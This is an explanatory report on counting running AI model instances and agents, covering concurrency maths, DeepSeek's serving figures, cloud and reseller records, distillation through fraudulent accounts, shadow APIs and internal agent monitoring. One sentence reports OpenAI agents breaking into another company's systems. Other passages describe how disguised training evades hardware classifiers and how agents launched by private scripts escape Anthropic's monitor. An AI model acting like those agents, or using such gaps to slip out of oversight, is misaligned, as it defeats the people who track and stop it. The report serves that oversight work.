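requests generating at once = total output tokens per second ÷ output speed of one request

The reasoning is the same as for Little's law. If requests produce K output tokens in a period of length T and spend a combined time A generating them, dividing the total output rate, K/T, by the average rate per request, K/A, gives A/T, the average number of requests generating tokens at once.

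The speed has to be total tokens divided by total generating time. Say two requests produce 1,000 tokens each, one at 10 tokens per second and the other at 50. The average of the two speeds is 30 tokens per second. But the requests took 120 seconds in total to produce 2,000 tokens, so the correct speed is 16.7 tokens per second. An operator who used 30 would get a count 44% too low.

The formula omits requests that are queued or in prefill. This usually matters little for long answers. For example, including a two-second wait before 40 seconds of generation would raise the count by only 5%. To estimate open sessions, the operator still has to divide the count by d, the fraction of time an agent has a request in progress.

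### DeepSeek's inference system

In early 2025, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published an unusually full account of its inference system, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. The account is old for this field, but it contains nearly everything the formula needs. In the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models read 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, at an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second. They ran on an average of 226.75 nodes, each with eight NVIDIA H800 chips, or about 1,800 chips.

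168 billion tokens in a day is an average of about 1.94 million per second. At 20 to 22 tokens per second for each request, that is 88,000 to 97,000 requests, so roughly 90,000 were generating at a time, or about 50 per chip.

An outsider might know only the number of nodes and how fast each could generate tokens. DeepSeek put a node's average output at about 14,800 tokens per second, so 227 nodes would generate 3.36 million tokens per second, or enough for about 160,000 requests at 21 tokens per second each. This estimate is almost 80% higher than the one from actual output.

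The gap arises because many of the nodes weren't generating anything. DeepSeek ran separate prefill and decode services, as Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) explains, and the 14,800 figure applies only to decoding. A prefill node read about 73,700 input tokens per second. The split between the two follows from the daily totals:

- **Prefill:** 608 billion input tokens per day is 7.04 million per second. At 73,700 each, this takes about 95 nodes.
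- **Decode:** 1.94 million output tokens per second, at 14,800 each, takes about 131 nodes.

Together they come to about 227 nodes, which matches DeepSeek's average only if the prefill rate includes the 56% of input tokens that DeepSeek retrieved from a cache. The outsider's mistake was to treat 95 prefill nodes as if they were generating text.

These figures are also averages for the day. DeepSeek used 278 nodes at its busiest, and if the same share of them were decoding at the same rate, about 113,000 requests would have been generating output at the same time.

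Someone who knows only the total token count could make a bigger error. Input and output together came to 776 billion tokens, and dividing that by the output speed gives about 430,000 requests, more than four times too many.

More recent disclosures often have this problem. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, by the research organization Epoch AI, cites Google's claim that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, a figure that very likely combines input and output. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for every output token, which leaves about 130 million output tokens per second. Google's claim doesn't include the speed per request. At 100 output tokens per second per request, Google would be serving about 1.3 million requests at once, and at 20 it would be serving about 6.5 million. With 25 input tokens per output token, which Epoch AI considers typical of coding agents,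 both estimates fall by about two-thirds.

Epoch AI also cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and estimates that this included about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. If each request generated 50 tokens per second, around 20,000 requests were running at once on average, or one for every four employees. The number would have been higher during working hours.

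### Why the same chips can hold very different numbers

The estimate from DeepSeek's chips was wrong by less than a factor of two because DeepSeek had published the speed of its own nodes. Without such a figure, an investigator has to use one from a benchmark, and benchmark results for the same model vary widely.

MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks for AI hardware. In April 2026, NVIDIA reported that its GB300 chips each generated 8,064 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf's server test, up from 2,907 six months earlier. The gain came from software on the same hardware. According to NVIDIA, the test requires at least 12.5 tokens per second for each user for 99% of tokens, so a GB300 could have served up to about 645 requests at once.

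SemiAnalysis, a research firm, runs a rival benchmark called InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX). Its *InferenceX Articles* explains that every system must trade total output against the speed each user gets. For DeepSeek-R1 at 50 tokens per second per user, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, SemiAnalysis reports throughput per chip of 74.2 tokens per second in *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, 982 in *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and 1,779 in *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*.

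These rates appear to include input tokens. SemiAnalysis prices a B300 at $2.26 per hour, which at 1,779 tokens per second comes to $0.35 per million tokens, the same price SemiAnalysis gives for a million total tokens. Only a ninth of the tokens are output, so the rates have to be divided by nine before they go into the formula.

| System running DeepSeek's V3 or R1 | Output tokens per second per chip | Speed of one request | Requests generating per chip |
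|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service, H800, February 2025 | 1,072 | 21 | 51 |
| SemiAnalysis, H100 | 8 | 50 | 0.16 |
| SemiAnalysis, H200 | 109 | 50 | 2.2 |
| SemiAnalysis, B300 | 198 | 50 | 4 |
| NVIDIA, GB300, earlier round | 2,907 | 12.5 or more | 233 at most |
| NVIDIA, GB300, April 2026 | 8,064 | 12.5 or more | 645 at most |

On these figures, 1,800 chips running a model of this design could be generating text for anywhere from 300 to more than a million requests. An operator that knows its hardware, software and speed per user could narrow this range a lot, but an outsider often couldn't.

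**Batch size.** Much of the spread comes from how many requests share a chip. Epoch AI models this for Kimi K2.6, an open model whose weights take up 500 GB. To generate a token, a rack of 72 GB200 chips has to read all the weights from memory, which takes just under a millisecond. The read takes as long for one request as for 500, so adding requests produces more tokens in almost the same time. In Epoch AI's theoretical model, this continues up to about 870 requests per rack. After that, computation becomes the bottleneck, and further requests only slow the others down.

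That point falls from about 870 requests to 130 when the input grows from 8,000 tokens to 25,000. This matters for agents, which resend a growing history with each step. A cache saves the server from processing the old text again, but the server still has to read the cache for every new token. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, depending mainly on input length. At its assumed minimum of 35 tokens per second per user, that is at most 14 million simultaneous requests with long inputs or 570 million with short ones.

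A model's total size is a poor guide to how many requests a chip can handle. In MLPerf's offline test, NVIDIA's GB300 generated 9,821 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (weights), but only 271 with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, while Llama uses all of them.

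The estimate depends on the software used to run the model. In May 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* described a system that ran DeepSeek's model on H100 chips, which are closely related to the H800, and produced 22,300 tokens per second per node with 2,000-token inputs. Applying this rate to DeepSeek's 131 decode nodes would raise the estimate from about 92,000 requests to 139,000. Software can make an even larger difference when a model is new. SemiAnalysis found that software improvements made DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of its release.

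**Idle capacity.** Operators keep spare replicas for busy periods, and these occupy chips even when idle. If a third of the allocated chips are idle, an estimate that assumes full use will be 50% too high.

Estimating from electricity use has the same problems, plus uncertainty about which chips are using the power. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system does more than ten times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation, but this is NVIDIA's own claim about one benchmark. In NVIDIA's figures for an earlier benchmark, reported in Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, the new chip has 2.5 to 3.7 times the performance of a GB300 but uses 2,300 watts instead of 1,400, so it does only about 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work per watt.

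Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, has designed a benchmark that reports the maximum number of concurrent users a system can sustain at a given speed. This would at least save investigators from converting token rates themselves.

### Text generated during training

Chips used for training often run instances too, although the estimates so far assume they don't. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt at an agent task is an agent session, sometimes with access to tools, although no customer asked for it.

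MLPerf added a benchmark for this kind of training in November 2026. Google used 640 of its Ironwood chips to train a model to the target accuracy on coding tasks in about 18 minutes. The system generated code and trained on it at the same time, so the training chips spent less than 3% of the time waiting. If half the chips in such a run were generating code, each handling 50 requests at once, 16,000 requests would be in progress, but the allocation record might list only one training job.

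It is also unclear which model those requests belong to, since the weights change during the run. To stop one checkpoint, a developer would have to find out which updates had produced it and whether any chips were still using it.

DeepSeek moved some of its nodes from inference to research and training at night. A meter that covered only the inference service would have shown fewer chips in use at night, even if the reassigned nodes had kept generating just as much text for a training run.

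### Telling training from inference by hardware signals

Researchers have looked for ways to identify what a chip is doing from physical measurements alone, mostly to verify future agreements that limit the training of powerful models. Cloud providers could use the same methods without reading their customers' data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites early classifiers that could distinguish AI workloads from ten model architectures with 95% accuracy.

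The methods work because training involves steps that inference doesn't. After the model processes some text (the forward pass), the training program calculates how to adjust each weight (the backward pass), which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. It then updates the weights. When many chips train one model together, they also stop to exchange results, so their power use falls and rises about once a second.

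Three papers study these effects at different distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters built into NVIDIA's chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measures current with a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole data center.

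| Paper | Test conditions | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on 9 chip models, in machines with up to 8 chips; one reading per second | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from everything else |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 chip; 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work |
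| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power data; at least two readings per second | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

A classifier with accuracy above 95% can still produce mostly false alerts when training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose a cloud provider checks 10,000 machines, of which 100 are training a model. The classifier would find about 99 of those 100, but it would also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four alerts would be false. The provider could reduce false alerts by watching each machine for longer, but this helps less if an unusual program keeps causing the same error.

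Kimpson and colleagues also had to limit false alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period means about three false alarms a day at every data center. They combined the evidence from the whole day and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They had no measurements from a real data center to test this on, so the result depends on whether real data centers behave like the simulation.

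All three papers also tested attempts to disguise training. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, when it hadn't been trained on that kind of disguise, but it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips. Disguise reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. In the simulation, 13% of runs with the most effective disguise escaped detection for a full day, but that disguise required 93% more computation in a small-scale test.

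Rahman and Tajdari's method works only if nobody falsifies the counters. An operator that controls the software could easily falsify them unless the hardware prevents it. An outside probe avoids this problem but requires physical access.

When counting instances, errors on ordinary work may cause more trouble than deliberate disguise. Kimpson and colleagues' method detects training by a regular rhythm in power use, but they warn that large batch jobs or servers that do only prefill could produce a similar rhythm. DeepSeek had about 95 nodes doing only prefill, so a service like it might look partly like training.

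Reinforcement learning is likely to cause the opposite error. A chip that only generates attempts for a training run never performs a backward pass, so its signals should look like inference. None of the three papers lists a test on a system that splits generation and training between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that training and inference will become harder to distinguish as they grow more alike. To count instances, a developer would probably do better to check whether a chip is generating text, whatever the text is for.

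### Upper limits from memory and power

Suppose a developer has shut down every known deployment of a model, but the scheduler still shows 200 GB200 chips in use that nobody can explain. Each chip has about 190 GB of memory, so together they have about 38,000 GB. If the model is Kimi K2.6, which has 500 GB of weights, the chips could hold at most 76 copies, with no memory left for processing requests.

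Memory also limits the number of requests. By Epoch AI's calculation, a request with about 8,500 tokens takes up 265 MiB of cache. With only one copy of the weights loaded, 200 chips would have room for about 135,000 such requests, or about 9,000 if each had 128,000 tokens. The limits are higher when requests begin with the same text and share part of the cache. This calculation doesn't depend on the speed of each request, which helps because somebody running a hidden operation might accept very slow output.

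The actual number could be anything from zero up to these limits. The meter also doesn't show which model is running. If it were a small model with 16 GB of weights, the chips could hold more than 2,000 copies. To learn which model it is, who started it and what its agents have permission to do, the developer has to inspect the machines or find the account that holds the allocation. Inspection is harder when a customer rents the chips from a cloud provider as bare metal and runs its own software on them.

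A power meter reading is much more conclusive when it shows that the chips are off, because a model cannot generate text on a machine without power. But if a customer has saved an agent's history and can reach another copy of the model elsewhere, the agent can continue from where it stopped.

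## What cloud providers and resellers can see

Several companies may run or sell the same model. A business that wants Claude can get it directly from Anthropic, through a cloud platform run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or from an intermediary that uses one of these. Each company has its own records, so a developer that counts only requests to its own servers will miss instances that run elsewhere.

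Customers can reach a model in four main ways. They can use the developer's own API or buy access to the model through a cloud provider. If the developer has published the weights, they can pay a hosting company to run them. They can also rent chips and run a model themselves. The table shows who can record each thing an investigator might want to count.

| Arrangement | Account | Requests | Prompts and outputs | Agent sessions | Replicas |
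|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Customer, or the developer if it runs the harness | Developer |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, and the customer if it turns on logging | AWS, and the customer if it turns on logging | Customer | AWS |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft and Anthropic | Microsoft and Anthropic | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines | Customer | Probably Anthropic, while Microsoft can see the chips |
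| Open weights run by a hosting company | Host | Host | Host | Customer | Host |
| Any model on rented chips | Cloud provider | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

A company in a position to record something may still choose not to, or may have promised not to under a zero-retention agreement.

The company that bills a customer also may not be the one that processes the customer's data. Amazon offers Claude Platform on AWS, for example, but the product belongs in the first row of the table. Under the service terms that AWS (2026) published in May, Anthropic processes the customer's content and metadata outside AWS, in a location it chooses, and the two companies may share account and usage information with each other. Amazon's Bedrock also offers Claude but works very differently.

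### Amazon Bedrock

On Bedrock, AWS runs the models itself. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns a separate account for each developer in each Region (a geographic group of data centers) and copies the developer's software into it. Developers can't get into these accounts, so they can't see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and outputs. Anthropic would have to ask AWS how many replicas of Claude are loaded there, and would presumably need AWS to shut them down.

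Customers can keep their own logs. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes an optional log that records each call's time, account, model, caller identity, token count, and prompt and output text. The log is off by default, so a customer who turns it on after an incident will have no record of earlier calls.

This log gives a good cumulative count of requests, but its documented fields give only the time of each call, not its end time or duration. To work out how many requests were in progress at a given time, the customer has to estimate how long each one lasted from its output tokens and an assumed speed.

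The log has no field for an agent's session either, but customers can record the session in other fields. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) explains how to attach labels such as a team or project to each call, and a harness could put a session identifier in one. The identity field can also include a session name, so a company that signs in each agent separately could count agents by session name.

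Even when the log is on, it may miss some calls. Each setting covers one account in one Region, so a company with three accounts that each use four Regions has 12 settings to check. The log also omits calls to the `bedrock-mantle` address, which accepts some of the same kinds of request as the address the log covers.

AWS keeps some content for its own use, to detect misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and AWS's *Data retention* describe rules that depend on the model:

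| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's models, except its open-weight ones | Prompts and outputs that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing, apart from images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material |

AWS staff may review flagged Fable requests, but AWS doesn't share this content with the developers. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are exempt from the Fable rule until the end of 2026.

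AWS could try to group 30 days of Fable prompts into sessions by comparing their text. For Opus 4.8, an investigator might have only AWS's billing records if the customer's logging was off.

Anthropic may learn a little about how people use Claude on Bedrock. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets AWS share information about the use of a model, but not customers' content, with that model's provider. In June 2026, AWS added a more specific clause about the metadata that Claude Code and some other Anthropic products may embed in their requests. Under this clause, AWS may tell Anthropic which of this metadata is present so that Anthropic can attribute usage to each product.

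Neither clause commits AWS to sending anything or mentions session identifiers. But even a monthly total of output tokens would let Anthropic estimate the average number of requests in progress. It would not show how many agents were involved or whether most of the activity happened on one day.

### Microsoft Foundry and Google Vertex

Anthropic sells two versions of Claude on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. In one, Anthropic hosts the model. In the other, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026), Azure (Microsoft's cloud) receives the requests and provides the chips used to answer them. But Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the model even in the Azure version and is responsible for processing the data.

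Anthropic gets more information from Azure than from Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that any prompts and outputs Anthropic retains stay on Azure, while identifiers, safety classifier scores, and usage and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. It doesn't specify what the identifiers refer to. If they identify each request and come with timestamps, Anthropic could count the requests in progress, but if they identify only customers, it would have to estimate that number from token totals.

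When Anthropic hosts the model, Microsoft still runs the endpoint that receives the customer's request. Both companies could log the same request, so anyone who combines their records would need to remove duplicates. In documentation from before the Azure version existed, Microsoft said it would give Anthropic the customer's contact information and usage volume.

Other models on Microsoft's platform work more like Bedrock. In what Microsoft calls serverless deployment, it runs the hosting infrastructure and processes the prompts and outputs itself. An investigator who knows only that a company used "a model on Azure" can't tell whom to ask for the logs.

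An older, archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* says that the technology Anthropic supplies doesn't give it access to customers' instances or content on Bedrock or Google's Vertex. In its terms for Vertex, Anthropic (2024) said that it received usage data without content, such as notifications about the volume of a customer's usage.

Adding up the figures from all these channels would give a fair total of requests, because each request normally runs in one place, but it would overcount customers and sessions. A company that uses Claude through both Anthropic's API and Bedrock has one account with Anthropic and another with AWS. If its software switches from Anthropic's API to Bedrock during an outage, an agent halfway through a task will appear as two shorter sessions, one in each company's records.

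### Open weights and rented chips

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model without telling the developer. Alibaba developed the Qwen models, for example, but *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists AWS as their seller. AWS has the customer's account, handles the requests and runs the replicas. Alibaba might receive some usage information under AWS's terms, but other hosts could run Qwen without giving Alibaba any.

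A host may also keep fewer records for open models. AWS's rule on retaining flagged requests to OpenAI's models exempts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. OpenAI can't recall these weights, so it may have less reason to insist that a host monitor their use.

A worldwide count of an open model's replicas would require figures from every host, and nobody has a complete list of hosts. Researchers have surveyed model servers reachable from the public internet, but these surveys can't find servers on a company's private network.

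A cloud provider that rents out chips knows which account has them, how many there are and for how long. It may also be able to guess from hardware signals whether the chips are training a model. If the customer installs its own serving software, the customer holds the request log and server metrics.

A cloud provider's customer may itself be a hosting company. Suppose a startup rents 500 chips, loads an open model and sells access to an app developer, whose app has 30,000 users. The cloud provider and the startup each have one customer, and only the app developer can easily tell which requests belong to the same conversation.

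### Many users behind one key

The same thing happens with closed models. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock allow a customer to use Claude in products for its own users, but not to resell the service itself without Anthropic's approval. A company that sells a tutoring app can therefore send every student's questions through one account, and the company is responsible for all activity under that account.

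Aggregators, which are one step further from the user, offer many developers' models through a single interface, so a customer needs only one account and one bill. If an aggregator uses its own key with Anthropic and sells Claude to 200 apps with a combined 50,000 daily users, Anthropic may see all of this activity under the aggregator's name.

An intermediary can send the developer an identifier for each user. OpenAI's API has an optional field called `safety_identifier` for this purpose, and Anthropic's has `metadata.user_id`. Both companies suggest using a hash or another code that doesn't reveal the user's name. If a student uses the tutoring app to request help with building a weapon, the developer can report the identifier to the app company, which can look up the student. Without the identifier, the developer may have to choose between warning the app company and blocking the whole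 app.

*Azure Anthropic Provider*, a page from the aggregator LLM Gateway, lists the safety identifier as "Forwarded" for Claude on Azure. But if an app doesn't supply an identifier, there may be nothing to forward, and if it uses one identifier for all its users, they will look like one person.

Even a perfect user identifier doesn't show how many agents are running. Among the 50,000 users in the example, perhaps 3,000 have a session open at noon, and some of those have ten sub-agents. To find this out, the developer would also need the intermediary to pass on session identifiers.

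Aggregators may also choose where to send each request based on price or which services are working. One agent's requests could go to Anthropic, then AWS, then Anthropic again. Of the three companies, only the aggregator handles the whole sequence, so its logs, if it keeps them, would be more useful than either provider's.

### Many accounts behind one customer

Someone who wants to hide can instead spread one operation over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of doing this. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to build a competitor, and it doesn't sell Claude in China.

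Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

An average account had about 670 exchanges. Over a month, that would be about 22 a day, fewer than a coding agent can make during a single task. A system that looked for unusually busy accounts could therefore miss many of these accounts. Usage varied a lot, however. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if it used fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

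Anthropic describes several kinds of evidence that connected the accounts:

- **Network and payment data.** Anthropic compared internet addresses and other signs of shared infrastructure. Some of the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek also used the same payment methods.
- **Timing.** DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized requests in identical patterns, as if software were dividing work among them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.
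- **Content.** Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt would arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at a narrow skill such as coding. Any one of them might look harmless.
- **Identity.** Metadata in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers.
- **Outside information.** Other companies had noticed the same actors on their own platforms, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public product plans.

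Anthropic expresses high confidence in these attributions, but its post doesn't include data that would let an outsider check them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the accused companies are its competitors. For counting, it matters less which company was behind the accounts than whether the accounts were working together. The evidence for that seems stronger, because independent customers would rarely share payment methods and send synchronized requests.

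The developers reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to it. Anthropic calls these services' networks of accounts "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms, and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Counting accounts is nearly useless here. Suppose a proxy network keeps 20,000 accounts open and replaces the 500 that Anthropic bans each day. After 30 days, the records will contain 35,000 accounts, although only 20,000 were ever open at once and the amount of work hasn't changed. Some accounts may also carry requests from dozens of the network's customers, and a single customer's requests may be spread over hundreds of accounts.

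If Anthropic correctly linked all 20,000 accounts to one proxy service, it would know that they belong to one operation, but not how many clients the service has or which requests come from each. To separate the clients, Anthropic would have to compare the prompts, as it seems to have done to identify the distillation campaigns. Where it can't see prompts, as on Bedrock, it would need AWS to compare them or to share signs of a common source. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other developers.

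### Stolen keys

A thief who steals a customer's key doesn't need to create an account, so the developer or cloud provider still sees one customer, even if the thief uses the key to start a thousand agents.

In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that attackers were testing stolen cloud credentials against ten AI services, apparently so that they could sell access while the victims paid. The attackers also checked whether the victim had turned on Bedrock's invocation log. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using keys stolen from its customers to sell access to OpenAI's models on Azure.

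These cases show that the trade exists, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its size. Requests from a new country or a sudden rise in usage may reveal a theft, but a careful thief can stay within the customer's normal range. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock require customers to report a compromised account promptly, but a customer may not notice the theft until the monthly bill arrives.

A developer that finds a stolen key should count the thief's sessions separately from the customer's. Because both use the same key, the developer would need to tell them apart by internet address or prompt text, or ask the customer which sessions it started. Revoking the key blocks further requests from both, so the developer may also have to warn the customer that its own agents are about to fail.

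### Shadow APIs

Some resellers may not be running the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't offer it. The seller uses its own credentials and doesn't disclose where it sends the requests. This definition excludes cloud providers' official services, and aggregators such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests.

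The researchers first looked for such services in the code published with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used model APIs, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for those APIs' addresses and repeated the process, eventually finding 17 services, which 187 academic papers had used.

The researchers then tested three of the services in detail. Each offered the same eight models, which made 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). To fingerprint each endpoint, the researchers sent it questions designed to bring out differences between models and compared the answers with those of known models.

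Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed because their answers most closely matched a different model from the one being sold. Three more matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from its normal ones. In the researchers' own test on endpoints whose models they knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints. At that rate, it would flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average.

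The 11 failures aren't equally serious for a count. In four cases, the answers matched another developer's model:

| Sold as | Closest match | Services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |

If the matches are correct, a user would believe they were running GPT-5, but OpenAI would have no record of the request because it never received it. The closest matches in the table are all small models with published weights, so the seller could run them cheaply on rented chips.

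In the other seven cases, the endpoint matched a different model from the same developer. Two endpoints sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but seemed to provide its ordinary chat model. However, two of the seven matched a larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to save money would have no obvious reason to do this, so the method may sometimes confuse closely related models. In these cases, the developer's total would be right, but the user's description of which model they ran could be wrong.

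A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee an identical service. All three services matched the fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the three services. Zhang and colleagues can't tell why. They caution that their results for these three services don't apply to the other 14, and that a service could change models after the test.

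When a shadow API does send requests to the real model, it uses the seller's keys. Eleven of the 17 services run on OneAPI or software derived from it. These open-source programs manage multiple keys, choose where to send each request and retry failures automatically. The developer may therefore receive one agent's requests from several accounts, and receive some of them twice.

The seller's logs could clear this up, but they may be impossible to get. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper.

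### Proposals to identify cloud customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that companies renting out computing power help governments oversee advanced AI. They would keep records, verify their customers' identities, classify what kind of work the chips are doing and measure how much computing each customer uses. The proposal resembles rules that require banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments.

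Verified identities would help a developer or government group accounts by owner. If 50 accounts that each rent 100 chips belong to one company, an investigator could add up the 5,000 chips and calculate the most replicas the company could run on them. The records wouldn't show how many agents were using those replicas.

A cloud provider's duty to identify its customers would also cover only whoever rents the chips. When Anthropic runs Claude on rented chips, the provider would identify Anthropic but not a proxy service that buys access from Anthropic. To reach the proxy's clients, the duty would have to extend to developers and then to resellers, and somebody running 20,000 fraudulent accounts is unlikely to keep honest records. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the types that fraudsters exploited most.

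The main objection is confidentiality. Many businesses use a cloud provider because it promises not to look at their data, and some of them compete with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These customers may not want the provider to study their work and report on it to a government.

Customers feel strongly about this, as the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. Anthropic required 30-day retention of the model's prompts and outputs on every platform. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* said that to use certain models, customers had to let AWS share their data with the developer. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* argued that this broke the promise that had led regulated companies to choose Bedrock. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* reports that Microsoft's lawyers had similar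 concerns about its staff using the model. AWS now does the required review itself and says it doesn't share content with developers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can do much of this work with non-confidential information they already have. To send a bill, a provider needs to know who is renting chips, how many, and for how long. It can keep these records longer and check the customer's identity without reading any prompts.

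This is a good answer for records of accounts and chips. It is weaker for sessions, because when customers don't send session identifiers, the usual way to link requests is to compare their content. Identity checks also leave the provider holding sensitive data, such as passports or company documents, that it has to protect from theft. The proposal limits the burden by concentrating on the most advanced AI, so a student who rents one chip for an afternoon wouldn't need to be included.

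The United States has come closest to adopting such a rule. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump signed in 2021, but the department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. The proposal wouldn't have covered American customers or required anyone to report how many copies of a model were running.

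The EU's AI Act has no general requirement for cloud providers to identify their customers. It mainly regulates companies that develop, sell or use AI, so a business that only rents out chips has few obligations under it. For now, contracts partly substitute for such a rule. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, for instance, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use Claude. But Anthropic would first need a reason to ask a particular customer, and on Bedrock it may have only a usage total to base that on.

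## How complete developers' internal records have proved

When a developer's own staff run its models on chips it controls, usually through its own harness, it doesn't have to ask a customer or cloud provider for logs, so it should be able to count these internal agents better than agents run by others. Anthropic published such a count in September 2026. OpenAI's records were tested harder that summer, when its agents broke into another company's systems and investigators had to work out which agents had taken part.

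### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic's post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes figures that AI developers could publish about themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, doing research and engineering work.

Anthropic gave this number as part of a measurement of oversight. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the three quantities as coverage, latency and escalation rate. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains them as how much agent activity the company monitors, how long a review takes, and how often the monitors flag something.

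According to Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by these agents before it happens, usually within seconds. In August, the monitor analyzed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and sends about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the most serious.

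The 100% coverage figure counts only actions that pass through the platform. If a researcher starts an agent with a private script on a test server, the agent's actions are missing from both the number monitored and the total, so coverage stays at 100%.

The 30,000 figure is the number of agents running at one time on the most-used platform alone, which press coverage doesn't always make clear. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports over 30,000 agents at the company at any one time but doesn't say that the count covers only that platform, so a reader could easily take a partial count for a complete one.

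### Checking the count against the decisions

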